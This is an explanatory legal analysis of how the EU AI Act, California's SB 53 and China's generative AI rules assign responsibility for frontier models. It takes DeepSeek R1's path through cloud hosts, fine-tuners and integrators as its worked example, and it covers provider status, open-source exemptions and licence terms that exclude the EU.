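# When hosting or fine-tuning a frontier AI model makes a company legally responsible for it

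## Who develops, hosts and modifies frontier models, and which laws apply

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They are large neural networks that can write text and code, answer questions and operate software. The European Union, California and China have each written rules for the companies behind such models, on matters such as risk assessment, public documentation and incident reporting. The rules call the responsible company a "provider" or a "developer". When a single company trains a model, runs it and sells access to it, that company is clearly the responsible one.

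Many models pass through several companies before they reach users. One company trains the model, another stores its files, another runs it on its servers, another trains it further, and another builds it into a product. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, went through all of these steps within a few weeks, so it is a good example.

### From DeepSeek to the user

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1 on 20 January 2025 with 671 billion parameters, according to BigDATAwire's *DeepSeek-R1 Models Now Available on AWS*. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Anyone with the weights file and powerful enough computers can run the model. DeepSeek attributed R1's reasoning ability to techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and the training program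 adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek is R1's original developer because it first trained the model.

DeepSeek then let anyone download the weights, which makes R1 an open-weight model. The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI* contrasts such models with closed ones, which customers can reach only through the developer's servers, and with strictly open-source ones, whose developers also publish the code and training data. R1 carries the MIT licence, as Outlook Business' *China’s AI Models Are Rewriting The Cost Of AI* notes. This permissive licence lets anyone use, change and resell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. A company could therefore build a business on R1 without signing anything with DeepSeek or even telling it.

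The files sit in a public repository run by Hugging Face, an American company whose website is a library of AI models. A host is a company that stores or runs someone else's model and gives customers access to it without training it further, and a repository is the simplest kind. Hugging Face also hosts models more actively. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that customers could rent servers through Hugging Face to run six smaller relatives of R1 and a compressed version of R1 made by a company called Unsloth.

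The large American cloud companies began offering DeepSeek R1 within ten days of its release. Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* (2025) is dated 29 January. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, followed on 30 January, and Google added R1 to its Vertex platform, with less publicity according to The Stack. Most customers of these platforms use a model through an application programming interface (API), without handling its weights. Their software sends a prompt over the internet, and the host's servers run the model and return the output.

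Hosting services attract users mostly because of the hardware R1 requires. The model needs at least 800 gigabytes of fast memory, according to The Stack. Bhagwat's *Introducing DeepSeek R1 Model-as-a-service on Vertex AI Model Garden* gives the usual minimum for a later version of R1 as eight Nvidia H200 processors, even for a single request. Few firms have such machines to spare, so although anyone can download R1, a great many of its users depend on a host in practice.

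AWS offered R1 through three forms of hosting. From 30 January customers could deploy it through a marketplace, on infrastructure they managed themselves. They could also use Custom Model Import, in which the customer uploads a file of weights and AWS runs it. According to AWS's *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock*, R1 was also in Bedrock's standard catalogue by March 2025. Bedrock is AWS's platform for AI models, and customers using the catalogue send prompts without setting anything up. *Open-Weight Frontier Models on AWS* (2026), an unofficial deployment guide, counts six such arrangements across AWS and says people constantly confuse them. The differences could matter legally. AWS chooses the models in its catalogue and offers them for sale, whereas with an import the customer chooses the model and AWS runs it. A rule that depends on who made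 a model available might therefore apply differently in the two cases.

The hosts were also already doing some of the safety work that the frontier laws require of a provider or developer, though they did it voluntarily and without changing R1's weights. Microsoft announced that R1 had gone through red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output) and other safety evaluations. It also applied a content filter by default, which customers could switch off. AWS strongly recommended its own filters and testing tools.

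AWS promises not to share customers' prompts or the model's outputs with any model provider, and Google Cloud's *Use open models* makes a similar promise about third parties. The same Google page refers customers who want details about a model to the model's documentation or publisher. So DeepSeek knows how it trained R1 but doesn't see how AWS's customers use it. AWS has the servers, the logs and the customer relationship, but it has to rely largely on what DeepSeek chose to publish about R1's training. If a law requires one company both to document the training and to report incidents, the information that company needs is divided between the developer and the host.

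### Companies that change the model

A modifier is a company other than the original developer that trains or otherwise alters an existing model. The most common method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller, selected set of examples to make it better at some task or change its style. Modifiers can also use reinforcement learning for this. In distillation, a company trains one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another to give it some of the other model's abilities. Quantisation, which Unsloth used to compress R1, stores the weights with fewer digits of precision. This reduces the memory a model needs but somewhat lowers its quality, and it usually involves little or no training.

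Some companies that modify models are large and have state backing. Rakuten, the Japanese internet group, launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, partly funded by a government programme. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the model's configuration files showed Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. The same article traces Sea-Lion, Singapore's flagship model, to Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Customers and regulators may therefore learn very little from a model's name about who did most of the training.

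DeepSeek also modifies other companies' models. Alongside R1 it released six small models, which it made by distillation, training existing Llama models from Meta and Qwen models from Alibaba on R1's outputs. Customers can fine-tune the Llama versions again, upload the result and have AWS run it, a service Amazon was advertising by the time it added R1 to its standard catalogue. In that case, Meta trained the base model, DeepSeek and then the customer modified it, and AWS hosts it.

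Integrators build a model into a product such as a chatbot or a coding tool, and users may see only the product. Kiro, AWS's coding tool, lets programmers pick GLM-5 or MiniMax M2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, from a menu. AWS is both the host and the integrator in this case. According to Kiro's announcement, GLM-5 runs on servers in Virginia and MiniMax M2.5 on servers in Virginia and Frankfurt, so a programmer can use a Chinese model in an American product on a server in Germany.

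### What the American clouds offer now

American clouds now routinely add Chinese models, which was still news in 2025. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) announced six additions on one day in February, all developed by Chinese companies. Besides DeepSeek and Alibaba, the cloud catalogues now include Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), Z.ai (which makes GLM) and MiniMax. The table draws on AWS's *Models at a glance*, Google Cloud's list of open models, and Microsoft's price lists for DeepSeek and Kimi models, all as of autumn 2026.

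| Platform | Chinese models on offer |
|---|---|
| AWS (Bedrock) | DeepSeek R1, V3.1 and V3.2; Kimi K2 Thinking, K2.5 and K3; GLM 4.7, 4.7 Flash, 5 and 5.3; MiniMax M2, M2.1 and M2.5; seven Qwen3 models |
| Google (Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform) | DeepSeek R1, V3.1, V3.2, V4.1-Flash and an OCR model; Kimi K2 Thinking; GLM 4.7, 5 and 5.2; MiniMax M2; four Qwen3 models |
| Microsoft (Foundry), DeepSeek and Kimi only | DeepSeek R1, V3, V3.1, V3.2, V4 Pro and V4 Flash; Kimi K2 Thinking, K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code |

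The lists of hosted models keep changing, and they vary by place. Google added DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as a public preview on 14 October 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. AWS launched its fully managed R1 in three American regions. In August 2026, the unofficial AWS guide still showed R1 only in those regions, but showed DeepSeek V3.2 in eleven, including Stockholm. This difference matters under European law, though a server's location does not settle where a company has offered a model.

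Commercial terms also vary. Microsoft's *Kimi-K2.6* describes a model that customers buy from Microsoft under a single licence, with "no third-party dependencies". For MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5, in the same catalogue, Microsoft explains that a second American host, Fireworks AI, runs the models, so customers get Fireworks's service through Microsoft. Asianet Newsable's *Kimi K3 Operator Moonshot Reportedly Files For Hong Kong IPO*, citing Reuters, reports that after launching Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot opened talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about receiving up to 30% of what they would earn from hosting it. AWS now lists K3, whatever the outcome of those talks. A host that pays the original developer can negotiate for safety documents as part of the deal, leverage that a host using R1 under the MIT licence lacks.

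### Three sets of rules

Two of the three main regimes pick out the models they cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common approximation for language models is

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens},$$

where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. A model with one billion parameters that trains on about 17 trillion tokens reaches roughly 10^23 FLOP. Each step up in the exponent means ten times as much computation.

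The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models fall on the provider, which is, in short, whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's indicative criterion for a general-purpose model is 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, images or video. The provider must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some relief for free and open-source releases. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August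 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) lists fines and model recalls among the Commission's enforcement tools. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, which would include R1 if it reached the EU market on its release.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers, defined as those who have trained a frontier model or begun to train one. The threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarizes the duties and penalties. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if someone's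 life is in imminent danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to companies that offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, whether or not they trained the underlying model. The measures set no compute threshold. A company is responsible for the content its service generates, and if the service could sway public opinion, the company must also undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities.

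A model's provider, developer and operator can be three different companies or a single one, and a regulator may not be able to reach any of them easily. For example, a firm in Berlin might fine-tune one of DeepSeek's distilled Llama models, host it on AWS in Frankfurt and offer it as a public chatbot. Meta, DeepSeek, AWS and the Berlin firm would each have contributed something different. Which of them must assess the model's risks, publish documents about it and report incidents?

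## When hosting a model in the EU makes a company its provider

Under the EU AI Act, a company does not become the provider of another company's model just by hosting it. A provider must have developed the model or had someone develop it, and an ordinary host has done neither. The European Commission has confirmed this for online repositories. Its published examples of providers don't include a cloud company that runs a model and charges for it, so the conclusion for those hosts is based on the wording of the Act.

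The examples appear in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a host has good reason to start with them.

### The three conditions

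Article 3(3) defines providers of AI systems and providers of models in the same sentence. For models, a company is the provider if

- it develops a general-purpose AI model or has one developed,
- it places that model on the market, and
- it does so under its own name or trademark, whether it charges or not.

Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as the "first making available" of a model on the EU market. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying the model for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. So the provider is the company that developed or commissioned the model and first supplied it commercially in the EU under its own name.

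The European Commission applies the market condition in Article 3(3) both to companies that develop a model and to companies that have one developed for them. It does so in the answers to common questions on its AI Act Service Desk, a help site for companies. The article could also be read as applying the condition only to the second group, which would make any developer a provider. The choice of reading makes no difference to a host, because both require it to have developed or commissioned the model.

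The phrase "has developed" could cover some cloud companies. If one company trains a model on behalf of another, which then places it on the market, the European Commission treats the second company as the provider. A cloud company that pays a laboratory to build a model and launches it under its own brand is therefore the provider, even if it never ran a training job. Less obvious cases depend on under whose authority the training took place, and contracts are part of the evidence.

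Offering a finished model is different from commissioning one. DeepSeek had trained R1 before AWS offered it, and AWS had no say in its training. Paying the developer a share of hosting revenue, as Moonshot sought for Kimi K3, doesn't by itself mean that the host had the model developed. Moonshot's talks with hosts began after it had launched the model.

### Why it matters who was first

DeepSeek publicly released R1's weights in January 2025. The European Commission's guidelines count uploading a model to a public repository, for direct download on the EU market, as placing it on the market. The Commission confirms that a free release of an open-source model can count too. If people in the EU could download R1 from the start, and DeepSeek released it in the course of its business, then R1 was on the EU market before the American clouds added it, so the clouds made it available again rather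 than placing it on the market.

One argument against this relies on the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, which the Commission wants companies to follow when they interpret "placing on the market". The Blue Guide applies the concept to each individual manufactured item, so every toaster has its own first sale, even if the manufacturer has sold that type for years. By analogy, each copy of R1 on a new cloud might have its own first supply, and the host might be the supplier.

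The toaster analogy fits models badly. The European Commission counts all later versions that a provider makes of its model as the same model, beginning with the large pre-training run, the main training run that gives the model its general abilities. The Service Desk explains that a version released today may therefore still have until August 2027 to comply, if the original model was on the market before August 2025. That would make little sense if every copy entered the market separately. The toaster argument also concerns only the market condition, so even if it were right, the host would still not have developed the model.

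### A cloud service as a channel to the market

The European Commission gives one list of examples showing who a model's provider is and another showing ways to place a model on the market. In the first list, if company A develops a model and uploads it to an online repository that company C hosts, A is the provider. The second list includes making a model available in the EU for the first time through a cloud computing service, which could be misread as making a cloud company the provider of any model it is the first to offer.

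The list of ways to place a model on the market doesn't establish that a company hosting a model is its provider, because it describes channels without identifying the provider in any of them. The list includes public repositories, and the Commission has already said that the developer stays responsible for models published there. It also includes app stores, as the channel for models inside mobile apps. If operating a channel were enough to make a company the provider, Apple would be the provider of every model that first reached Europe inside an iPhone app, an outcome nobody seems to want.

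Someone could still object that a cloud host does much more than a repository, because it selects the models, runs them, sets the price and signs the contract with the customer. *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* (2025), a guide by the law firm Weil, offers some support for treating such hosts as providers. According to the guide, the definition covers original developers and also organisations that "commission, modify, fine-tune or otherwise commercialise models". On that reading, AWS would be the provider of every model in its catalogue.

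The phrase is broader than the definition in Article 3(3), which Weil quotes in full. The definition doesn't mention commercialising, and it covers free as well as paid supply, so charging for access can't be the deciding factor. For integrators, Weil's guide also concludes that the duties for the model generally stay with the developer that first placed it on the market. This counts against the broader phrase, which looks like loose drafting.

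The hardest case for a host is a closed model that reaches the EU only through its cloud, because the host's launch is what first makes the model available there. The better view is that the developer places the model on the market and uses the cloud to do it. The European Commission takes this approach when a developer first supplies a model on the EU market to an integrator, a company that then builds it into a product. The developer is the model's provider in that case. A host adds less than an integrator, so it would be strange to treat the host more severely. The result could differ if the developer had refused to let anyone use its model in the EU.

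### Four cases

The table shows how the three conditions apply to companies that deal in an open-weight model that people in the EU can already download, assuming none of these companies commissioned the model.

| Company | Developed the model? | First to supply it in the EU? | Under its own name? | Provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository that stores the developer's files | No | No, the developer was | No | No |
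| Cloud host that sells API access to unmodified weights | No | No | Usually not | No, on the wording |
| Host that quantises the weights | Only if the change is significant | Only if the change is significant | Usually not | Very unlikely |
| Company that sells the unmodified model under a new name | No | No | Yes | Probably not |

AWS does not become the provider of another company's model by offering it through a paid API, whether the model is in AWS's catalogue or comes through its import service. The two services differ in who supplies the model to whom, but AWS didn't develop the model in either case. Google is the provider of its own Gemini models and a host for DeepSeek's, although customers find both on the same platform.

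The large cloud companies describe their role in commercial terms. Microsoft sells Kimi K2.6, for example, but the product still carries Moonshot's name. Fireworks AI runs Kimi K2.5 for Microsoft's customers, so Moonshot's model reaches them through two hosts, neither of which developed it.

IONOS, a German cloud company, sets out three roles under the AI Act in the documentation for its AI Model Hub, a catalogue of open-weight models. It describes the developers as the providers of the models, the customer as a deployer (the Act's word for an organisation that uses an AI system), and itself as having a separate role. The Act's wording supports this reading, although IONOS has an obvious interest in it and a host can't choose its legal status by writing it into its documentation.

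A host that quantises a model's weights is also a modifier. When the original provider quantises its own model, the Commission considers the result to be the same model. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) point out in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that this rule doesn't extend to other companies. When another company modifies the model, the Commission asks whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than a third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change.

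Quantisation comes nowhere near a third. Suppose the developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens, and the host runs one million tokens through it to work out how best to round the weights. Even if each of those tokens cost as much computation as a token in training, the host would have used

$$\frac{10^{6}}{10^{13}} = 10^{-7}$$

of the original compute, or one ten-millionth. Some methods of quantisation need no text at all.

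Because the compute figure is only an indication, a crude quantisation that destroyed many of the model's abilities could in theory still count as a significant change. The Commission's wording covers changes in general, not only improvements. But a host has a strong commercial reason not to ruin the model it sells, and it would be odd to make a company a provider for making a model worse. If the host fine-tunes the model, however, the one-third test can decide whether it becomes a provider.

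Suppose a company downloads R1, changes nothing and sells access to it under its own brand, as the MIT licence permits. The company meets the name condition, but it didn't develop the model and wasn't the first to supply it in the EU. Going by the wording, DeepSeek remains the provider. This result is uncomfortable because customers may not know that DeepSeek was involved and would naturally ask the seller for documentation.

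The best argument for the opposite result comes from ordinary product law. Under the EU's general product rules, a company that sells a product under its own brand usually takes on the manufacturer's duties, even if another company made it. Article 25 of the AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems. An importer, distributor, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system already on the market if it puts its name or trademark on the system or substantially modifies it. It also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk.

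Article 25 doesn't cover the company selling a renamed R1, though, because it applies to high-risk AI systems and R1 by itself is a model, not a system. A high-risk system is one built for a sensitive use listed in the Act, such as ranking job applicants, or one that serves as a safety component of a regulated product. Article 25 also makes it harder to argue that renaming a general-purpose model makes a company its provider, because the legislators wrote a renaming rule for high-risk systems but put none in the chapter on general-purpose models. If the company built the renamed R1 into a tool for ranking job applicants, it could become the provider of that tool, while DeepSeek would remain the provider of the model inside it.

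Some developers may try to settle the matter by contract. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), another law firm's guide, suggests a licence clause stating that a customer that releases a modified model under its own name becomes the provider. Such a clause can decide who compiles the documents and who pays any fine, but whom the AI Office treats as the provider depends on the Act. Orrick also warns that extra contract terms can cause problems for open-source models, whose developers have lighter duties only if users are free to modify and distribute the model.

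A new brand name can still suggest that a company is a model's provider, because the company may have commissioned the model or trained an existing one so heavily that it became a new model. Rakuten AI 3.0, for example, is built on DeepSeek V3. If it were offered in the EU, whether it counted as a new model would depend more on how much training Rakuten did than on the name.

### Importers and distributors

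When a manufacturer is outside the EU, EU product law normally makes the importer answerable to the authorities for the goods it brings in. A European cloud company that offers a Chinese model looks rather like an importer, so it might expect to have an importer's duties even if it isn't the model's provider.

A company that offers only a model doesn't have the duties of an importer or distributor, because the AI Act defines both roles in terms of AI systems. An importer is a person in the EU who places on the market an AI system bearing the name or trademark of someone outside the EU. A distributor is anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider and the importer, who makes an AI system available. The European Commission makes the same distinction, saying that the rules on AI systems cover several roles, while those on general-purpose models "only regulate the 'provider'".

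The Act requires importers and distributors to check that a high-risk AI system has the required marking and documents before they supply it, but it doesn't require a comparable check from a company that hosts a model. The Commission concludes, for example, that an employer buying licences for its staff to use a model already on the EU market doesn't have to verify the model's compliance. The same reasoning should apply to a host, although a host supplies the model to far more people.

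Models and systems are harder to tell apart in a cloud catalogue. According to recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, a model becomes a system when someone adds further components, "such as for example a user interface". An API that returns text is close to a bare model. A web page where customers can chat with the model is a user interface, so a host that offers one is plausibly supplying an AI system as well. It is less clear whether adding a content filter, as Microsoft did by default with R1, also turns a model into a system.

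A host that becomes a system's provider in this way takes on duties for the system, not for the model. For a general chatbot, that mostly means making sure people know they are talking to a machine. If AWS offers the Kiro tool in the EU under its own name, it would be the provider of Kiro, and Z.ai would still be the provider of the GLM-5 model that programmers can select inside it.

### Paid hosting and the open-source exemption

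Hosts that charge for access to an open-source model may also affect the original developer's obligations. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, from preparing documentation for integrators and, if they are outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk or to models that the provider monetises. AWS and Microsoft charge for access to DeepSeek's models, which raises the question of whether DeepSeek loses the exemption as a result.

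*Generally Speaking* (2025), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, lists payment for access to the platform or website that hosts a model as a form of monetisation. A developer might conclude that any paid hosting ends a model's open-source exemption. Without a further limit, R1 would have lost the exemption as soon as any cloud company charged for it, whatever DeepSeek did.

The guidelines are narrower. The European Commission counts a paid platform as monetisation where the model is "exclusively hosted by the provider" on that platform. AWS's hosting of R1 meets neither condition, because AWS isn't the model's provider and anyone can still download the weights for free. The Commission also accepts paid services alongside an open model as long as nobody has to buy them and free access to the model remains. By that logic, DeepSeek could sell API access itself and keep the exemption.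 AWS customers pay for the use of its processors, and can avoid the charge by running the model on other hardware.

Revenue sharing is riskier for the developer's exemption. Suppose Moonshot receives a percentage of what a cloud company earns from one of Moonshot's models. If the licence lets every host use the weights for free, and the cloud company pays for something extra such as technical help, the payment fits the Commission's description of an optional service. If the licence requires large hosts to pay, the exemption doesn't apply. The Commission counts licences that require payment for commercial use, or for use above a certain scale, as a form of monetisation. It also rejects licences that require a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users.

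So a developer can lose the exemption through its own licence terms, but not because an unrelated company charges for hosting. A developer that lost it would only have more documents to prepare, and none of its duties would move to the host.

### Whether platforms need a role of their own

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche wrote their paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Amazon and Microsoft, which run large model catalogues, supported the project, though CERRE states that the companies are not responsible for the paper's contents. They object that the Act is written for a simple chain, in which a developer supplies a model directly to the company that builds a product with it. A platform offering hundreds of models from many developers has no obvious place in that chain.

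Meyers and colleagues find that each of the available roles fits platforms badly. Distributors mostly deal in AI systems, while platforms mostly offer models. Meyers and colleagues argue that calling the platform a provider "would not seem correct" if the model is also available elsewhere, and that a platform couldn't perform many of a provider's duties. Article 25 requires companies that supply tools and components for high-risk systems to cooperate with the makers of those systems, but it doesn't necessarily cover the platform through which a component passes.

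The point about what a platform can do is strong for some duties. Microsoft's catalogue had more than 1,700 models when the paper appeared. If Microsoft were the provider of all of them, it would have to publish a summary of the training data for each one, though it had no part in training most of them. The point is much weaker for other duties, because a host can protect its own copy of the weights against theft, and its logs would help it notice a serious incident.

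The Commission's position partly answers CERRE. If the rules on models regulate only providers, a host doesn't need to fit any of the Act's roles, and CERRE's difficulty in finding one for it shows only that the Act doesn't regulate hosts. That settles the legal question reasonably well, but it doesn't address CERRE's practical concern that platforms could pass on news about incidents, security flaws and updates, yet the Act gives them no part in doing so.

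For many hosted models, there isn't much of a system for passing on such news. Meyers and colleagues note that providers of models without systemic risk have no duty to monitor them after release. The Act also does not require those providers to exchange information about serious incidents with the companies that build on their models. If a host discovered that customers were using such a model to cause serious harm, the chapter on general-purpose models would not require the host to tell the developer, or the developer to act if told.

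Meyers and colleagues would rather make every company in the chain responsible for sharing the information the others need. They would also let a platform's role depend on how much it supervises or selects its models, so less would be expected of a pure repository such as Hugging Face than of a commercial cloud. This is a sensible division of work, and it would make the difference between AWS's catalogue and its import service matter legally. The AI Office could encourage it through guidance, but making it compulsory for companies that only host models would take new legislation, because the present chapter imposes duties only on providers.

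## What happens when the developer is abroad or excludes the EU

A developer outside the EU that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market is its provider, with the same duties as a European developer. It can avoid those duties by clearly ruling out any use of the model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The Commission's guidelines don't cover a company that only hosts such a model. They also describe the AI Office's powers mainly as powers over providers, which makes those powers hard to use when the provider is in China and its model runs on servers in Frankfurt.

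### Foreign developers and their representatives

Under Article 2(1)(a), the AI Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. If DeepSeek trains a model in China and offers it in France, it is a provider, just like the French developer Mistral.

Article 54 requires only foreign developers to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the EU market. The representative serves as the regulator's point of contact. According to Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the representative must do more than receive correspondence, so a developer also has to consider staffing, internal procedures and liability. Acting as the representative doesn't make a company the model's provider. A European cloud company could agree to represent Moonshot, but hosting a Kimi model wouldn't by itself make it Moonshot's representative.

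Developers of free and open-source models don't need a representative unless the model has systemic risk. The European Commission, citing recital 102, says the open-source exemptions exist because open models can contribute to research and economic growth, and because a developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage has already been fairly transparent.

Transparency is a good reason to exempt open models from technical documentation, but a poor reason to exempt their developers from appointing an EU representative. Anyone can study R1's behaviour by running it, but the AI Office still needs someone to ask about the training data. If R1 qualifies for the exemption, DeepSeek must still adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data, but it doesn't need a representative in the EU to answer questions about either.

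By the usual approximation, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches the systemic-risk threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Its developer then loses the exemption and must notify the Commission. If it doesn't, the Commission can designate the model without a notification, and the stricter duties apply from when the model reached the threshold, even if the designation comes much later. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. In that case, the duties start when the developer learns of the decision.

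So a developer can't keep the exemption by ignoring the Commission, but it can make the Commission's work harder by refusing to disclose the model's training compute, which someone then has to estimate.

### When a model reaches the EU inside a product

Suppose a Chinese developer licenses a model to a company in Singapore. The Singaporean company builds it into a customer-service tool and sells the tool to shops in Spain. The developer has never dealt with anyone in the EU. The European Commission works out who the model's provider is as follows:

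1. The model enters the EU market when the tool does, even though the developer supplied it in Singapore.
2. The developer is the provider of the model, and the Singaporean company may be the provider of the tool, which is an AI system with its own rules.
3. If the developer had excluded distribution and use of the model in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the Singaporean company is the provider of the model instead. The exclusion has to cover building the model into systems meant for the EU.

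The Commission says it wants every general-purpose model used in the EU to comply with the Act. If a foreign sale kept a model outside the Act, any developer could avoid the Act's duties by selling through an intermediary in Singapore.

The rule can make a developer responsible for a launch it knew nothing about. This is less harsh than it sounds, because the developer can prevent it by excluding the EU in its licence, and the integrator at least knows where it sells its product. R1's MIT licence doesn't exclude the EU, so if the Singaporean tool ran on R1, DeepSeek would be the provider of the model inside it.

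The part of the rule that makes the integrator responsible has weaker support in the Act. Article 3(3) requires a provider to have developed the model or had it developed, and the Singaporean company did neither. The wording does support exempting the developer, because making a model available means supplying it "for distribution or use on the Union market", and a developer that forbids such use arguably hasn't done that. But exempting the developer doesn't make the integrator meet the definition, so on a strict reading a model excluded from the EU has no provider.

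The Commission can answer that, under recital 97, the rules on models should apply when a model forms part of an AI system, which would be impossible if nobody were responsible for the model. The Court of Justice considers a law's purpose as well as its wording, so it might accept this argument. A fined integrator would still have a serious argument that the guidelines go beyond the Act. Until a court decides, the AI Office will probably follow its own guidelines.

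An integrator in this position would have a hard time complying, because it would have to document the training of a model it didn't train, and the developer, which has that information, wanted the model kept out of the EU. The Commission limits the duties of a company that modifies a model to the modification, but its guidelines contain no such limit for an integrator that takes over a model whose developer excluded the EU.

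### Whether a licence term is enough

Some licences are clearer than others about the EU. The table applies the Commission's test to four invented terms.

| Term in the licence | Does it exclude the EU? |
|---|---|
| "We built this model for users in Asia." | No. It forbids nothing. |
| Companies based in the EU may not use the model. | Probably not. A company in Singapore may still sell Europeans a product that contains it. |
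| Nobody may use or distribute the model in the EU. | Probably, although it doesn't mention products that contain the model. |
| Nobody may use or distribute the model in the EU, or build it into products for the EU market. | Yes, if the developer behaves accordingly. |

If a developer banned only European companies from using its model, it would lose them as customers but still be the model's provider whenever a non-European company sold a product containing the model in Europe.

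A developer may have no way to enforce even the broadest term excluding the EU once the model's weights are public. The law firm Slaughter and May discusses a similar problem for AI systems. Under the Commission's transparency guidelines, unauthorised use in the EU should not by itself trigger a provider's obligations. But the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems suggest that restrictions in terms of use may not be enough to keep a provider outside the rules. The firm finds no clear answer to what else a provider would need to show.

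Those guidelines concern systems, so they apply to models only by analogy. For models, the Commission asks whether the developer clearly communicated that the EU was excluded, not whether the exclusion worked. That wording favours treating a complete and prominent licence term as enough. Open-weight developers also could never pass a test of whether the exclusion worked, because they can't control the copies that other people make.

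The developer's conduct could still undermine the exclusion. If its licence forbids all use in the EU but its sales staff sign up customers in Milan, the exclusion is hardly unequivocal. Taking a share of what a host earns from EU customers would seem to undermine it just as much.

The Commission's exclusion rule is harder to apply to public downloads because it covers models that a developer first supplies outside the EU. If the developer puts the weights on Hugging Face and people in Germany can download them, the upload might itself place the model on the EU market, because the Commission counts uploads "for direct download on the Union market". The exclusion rule would then not apply. The developer could reply that its licence shows the upload was not for the EU market. This is the more natural reading of "for", but the guidelines don't settle the point. To be safer, the developer can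 also block downloads from EU addresses. Determined users will get around the block, but it makes the developer's intention much harder to dispute.

Only a model's first supply in the EU places it on the market there. If European companies have already been using a model for two years, its developer can't undo that placement by adding an EU exclusion to the licence, although it may be able to keep its next model out of the EU.

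A developer that excludes the EU also loses the open-source exemption. The Commission requires an open-source licence to let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. It allows some restrictions on dangerous uses, and it allows security checks on users only if they don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. A ban on all EU users is neither a security check nor a restriction on dangerous uses. If the exclusion were badly drafted and the AI Office found it unclear, the developer would still be the provider and, without the exemption, would need both technical documentation and an EU representative. An integrator that became the provider couldn't claim the exemption either, because the model's licence still wouldn't qualify.

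### Hosting a model that excludes the EU

Suppose a German cloud company downloads such a model, ignores the licence and sells API access to customers in Munich. The developer could sue the company for breaking the licence, but it is less clear whether the company is also the model's provider under the AI Act.

The exclusion rule transfers the provider role to a company that integrates the model into a system and places that system on the EU market or puts it into service there. A host that only returns text through an API does none of this and didn't develop the model, so the wording of the rules doesn't make it the provider.

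The rule's purpose, however, supports holding the host responsible. The host brought the model to the EU against the developer's wishes, knowingly if it read the licence. It seems odd to hold an integrator responsible for that but not the host. The Commission says that its examples of providers need case-by-case assessment, so the AI Office might try to extend the rule to hosts. But the rule already stretches Article 3(3) to cover integrators, and extending it to hosts would also go beyond the text of the guidelines, so the host has the better argument.

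That leaves the host's customers. By the logic of the exclusion rule, each one that integrates the model could become its provider. A software company in Munich that builds a product on the API and sells it in the EU has integrated the model. So has a company that builds a tool for its own staff, because putting a system into service includes a company's first use of its own system. The guidelines describe a developer supplying an integrator outside the EU, so they would have to be extended somewhat to cover customers of a German host. If the AI Office did extend them, hundreds of customers of a single host could become responsible for a model whose weights they don't have.

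These customers may not know about the exclusion. The rule depends on what the developer did, but a customer who buys access from a cloud catalogue may never have read the developer's licence. A host outside the EU can cause the same problem, for example by serving the model from Virginia to an American company that sells its product in Europe. Hosts that offer such models should repeat the exclusion in their own terms.

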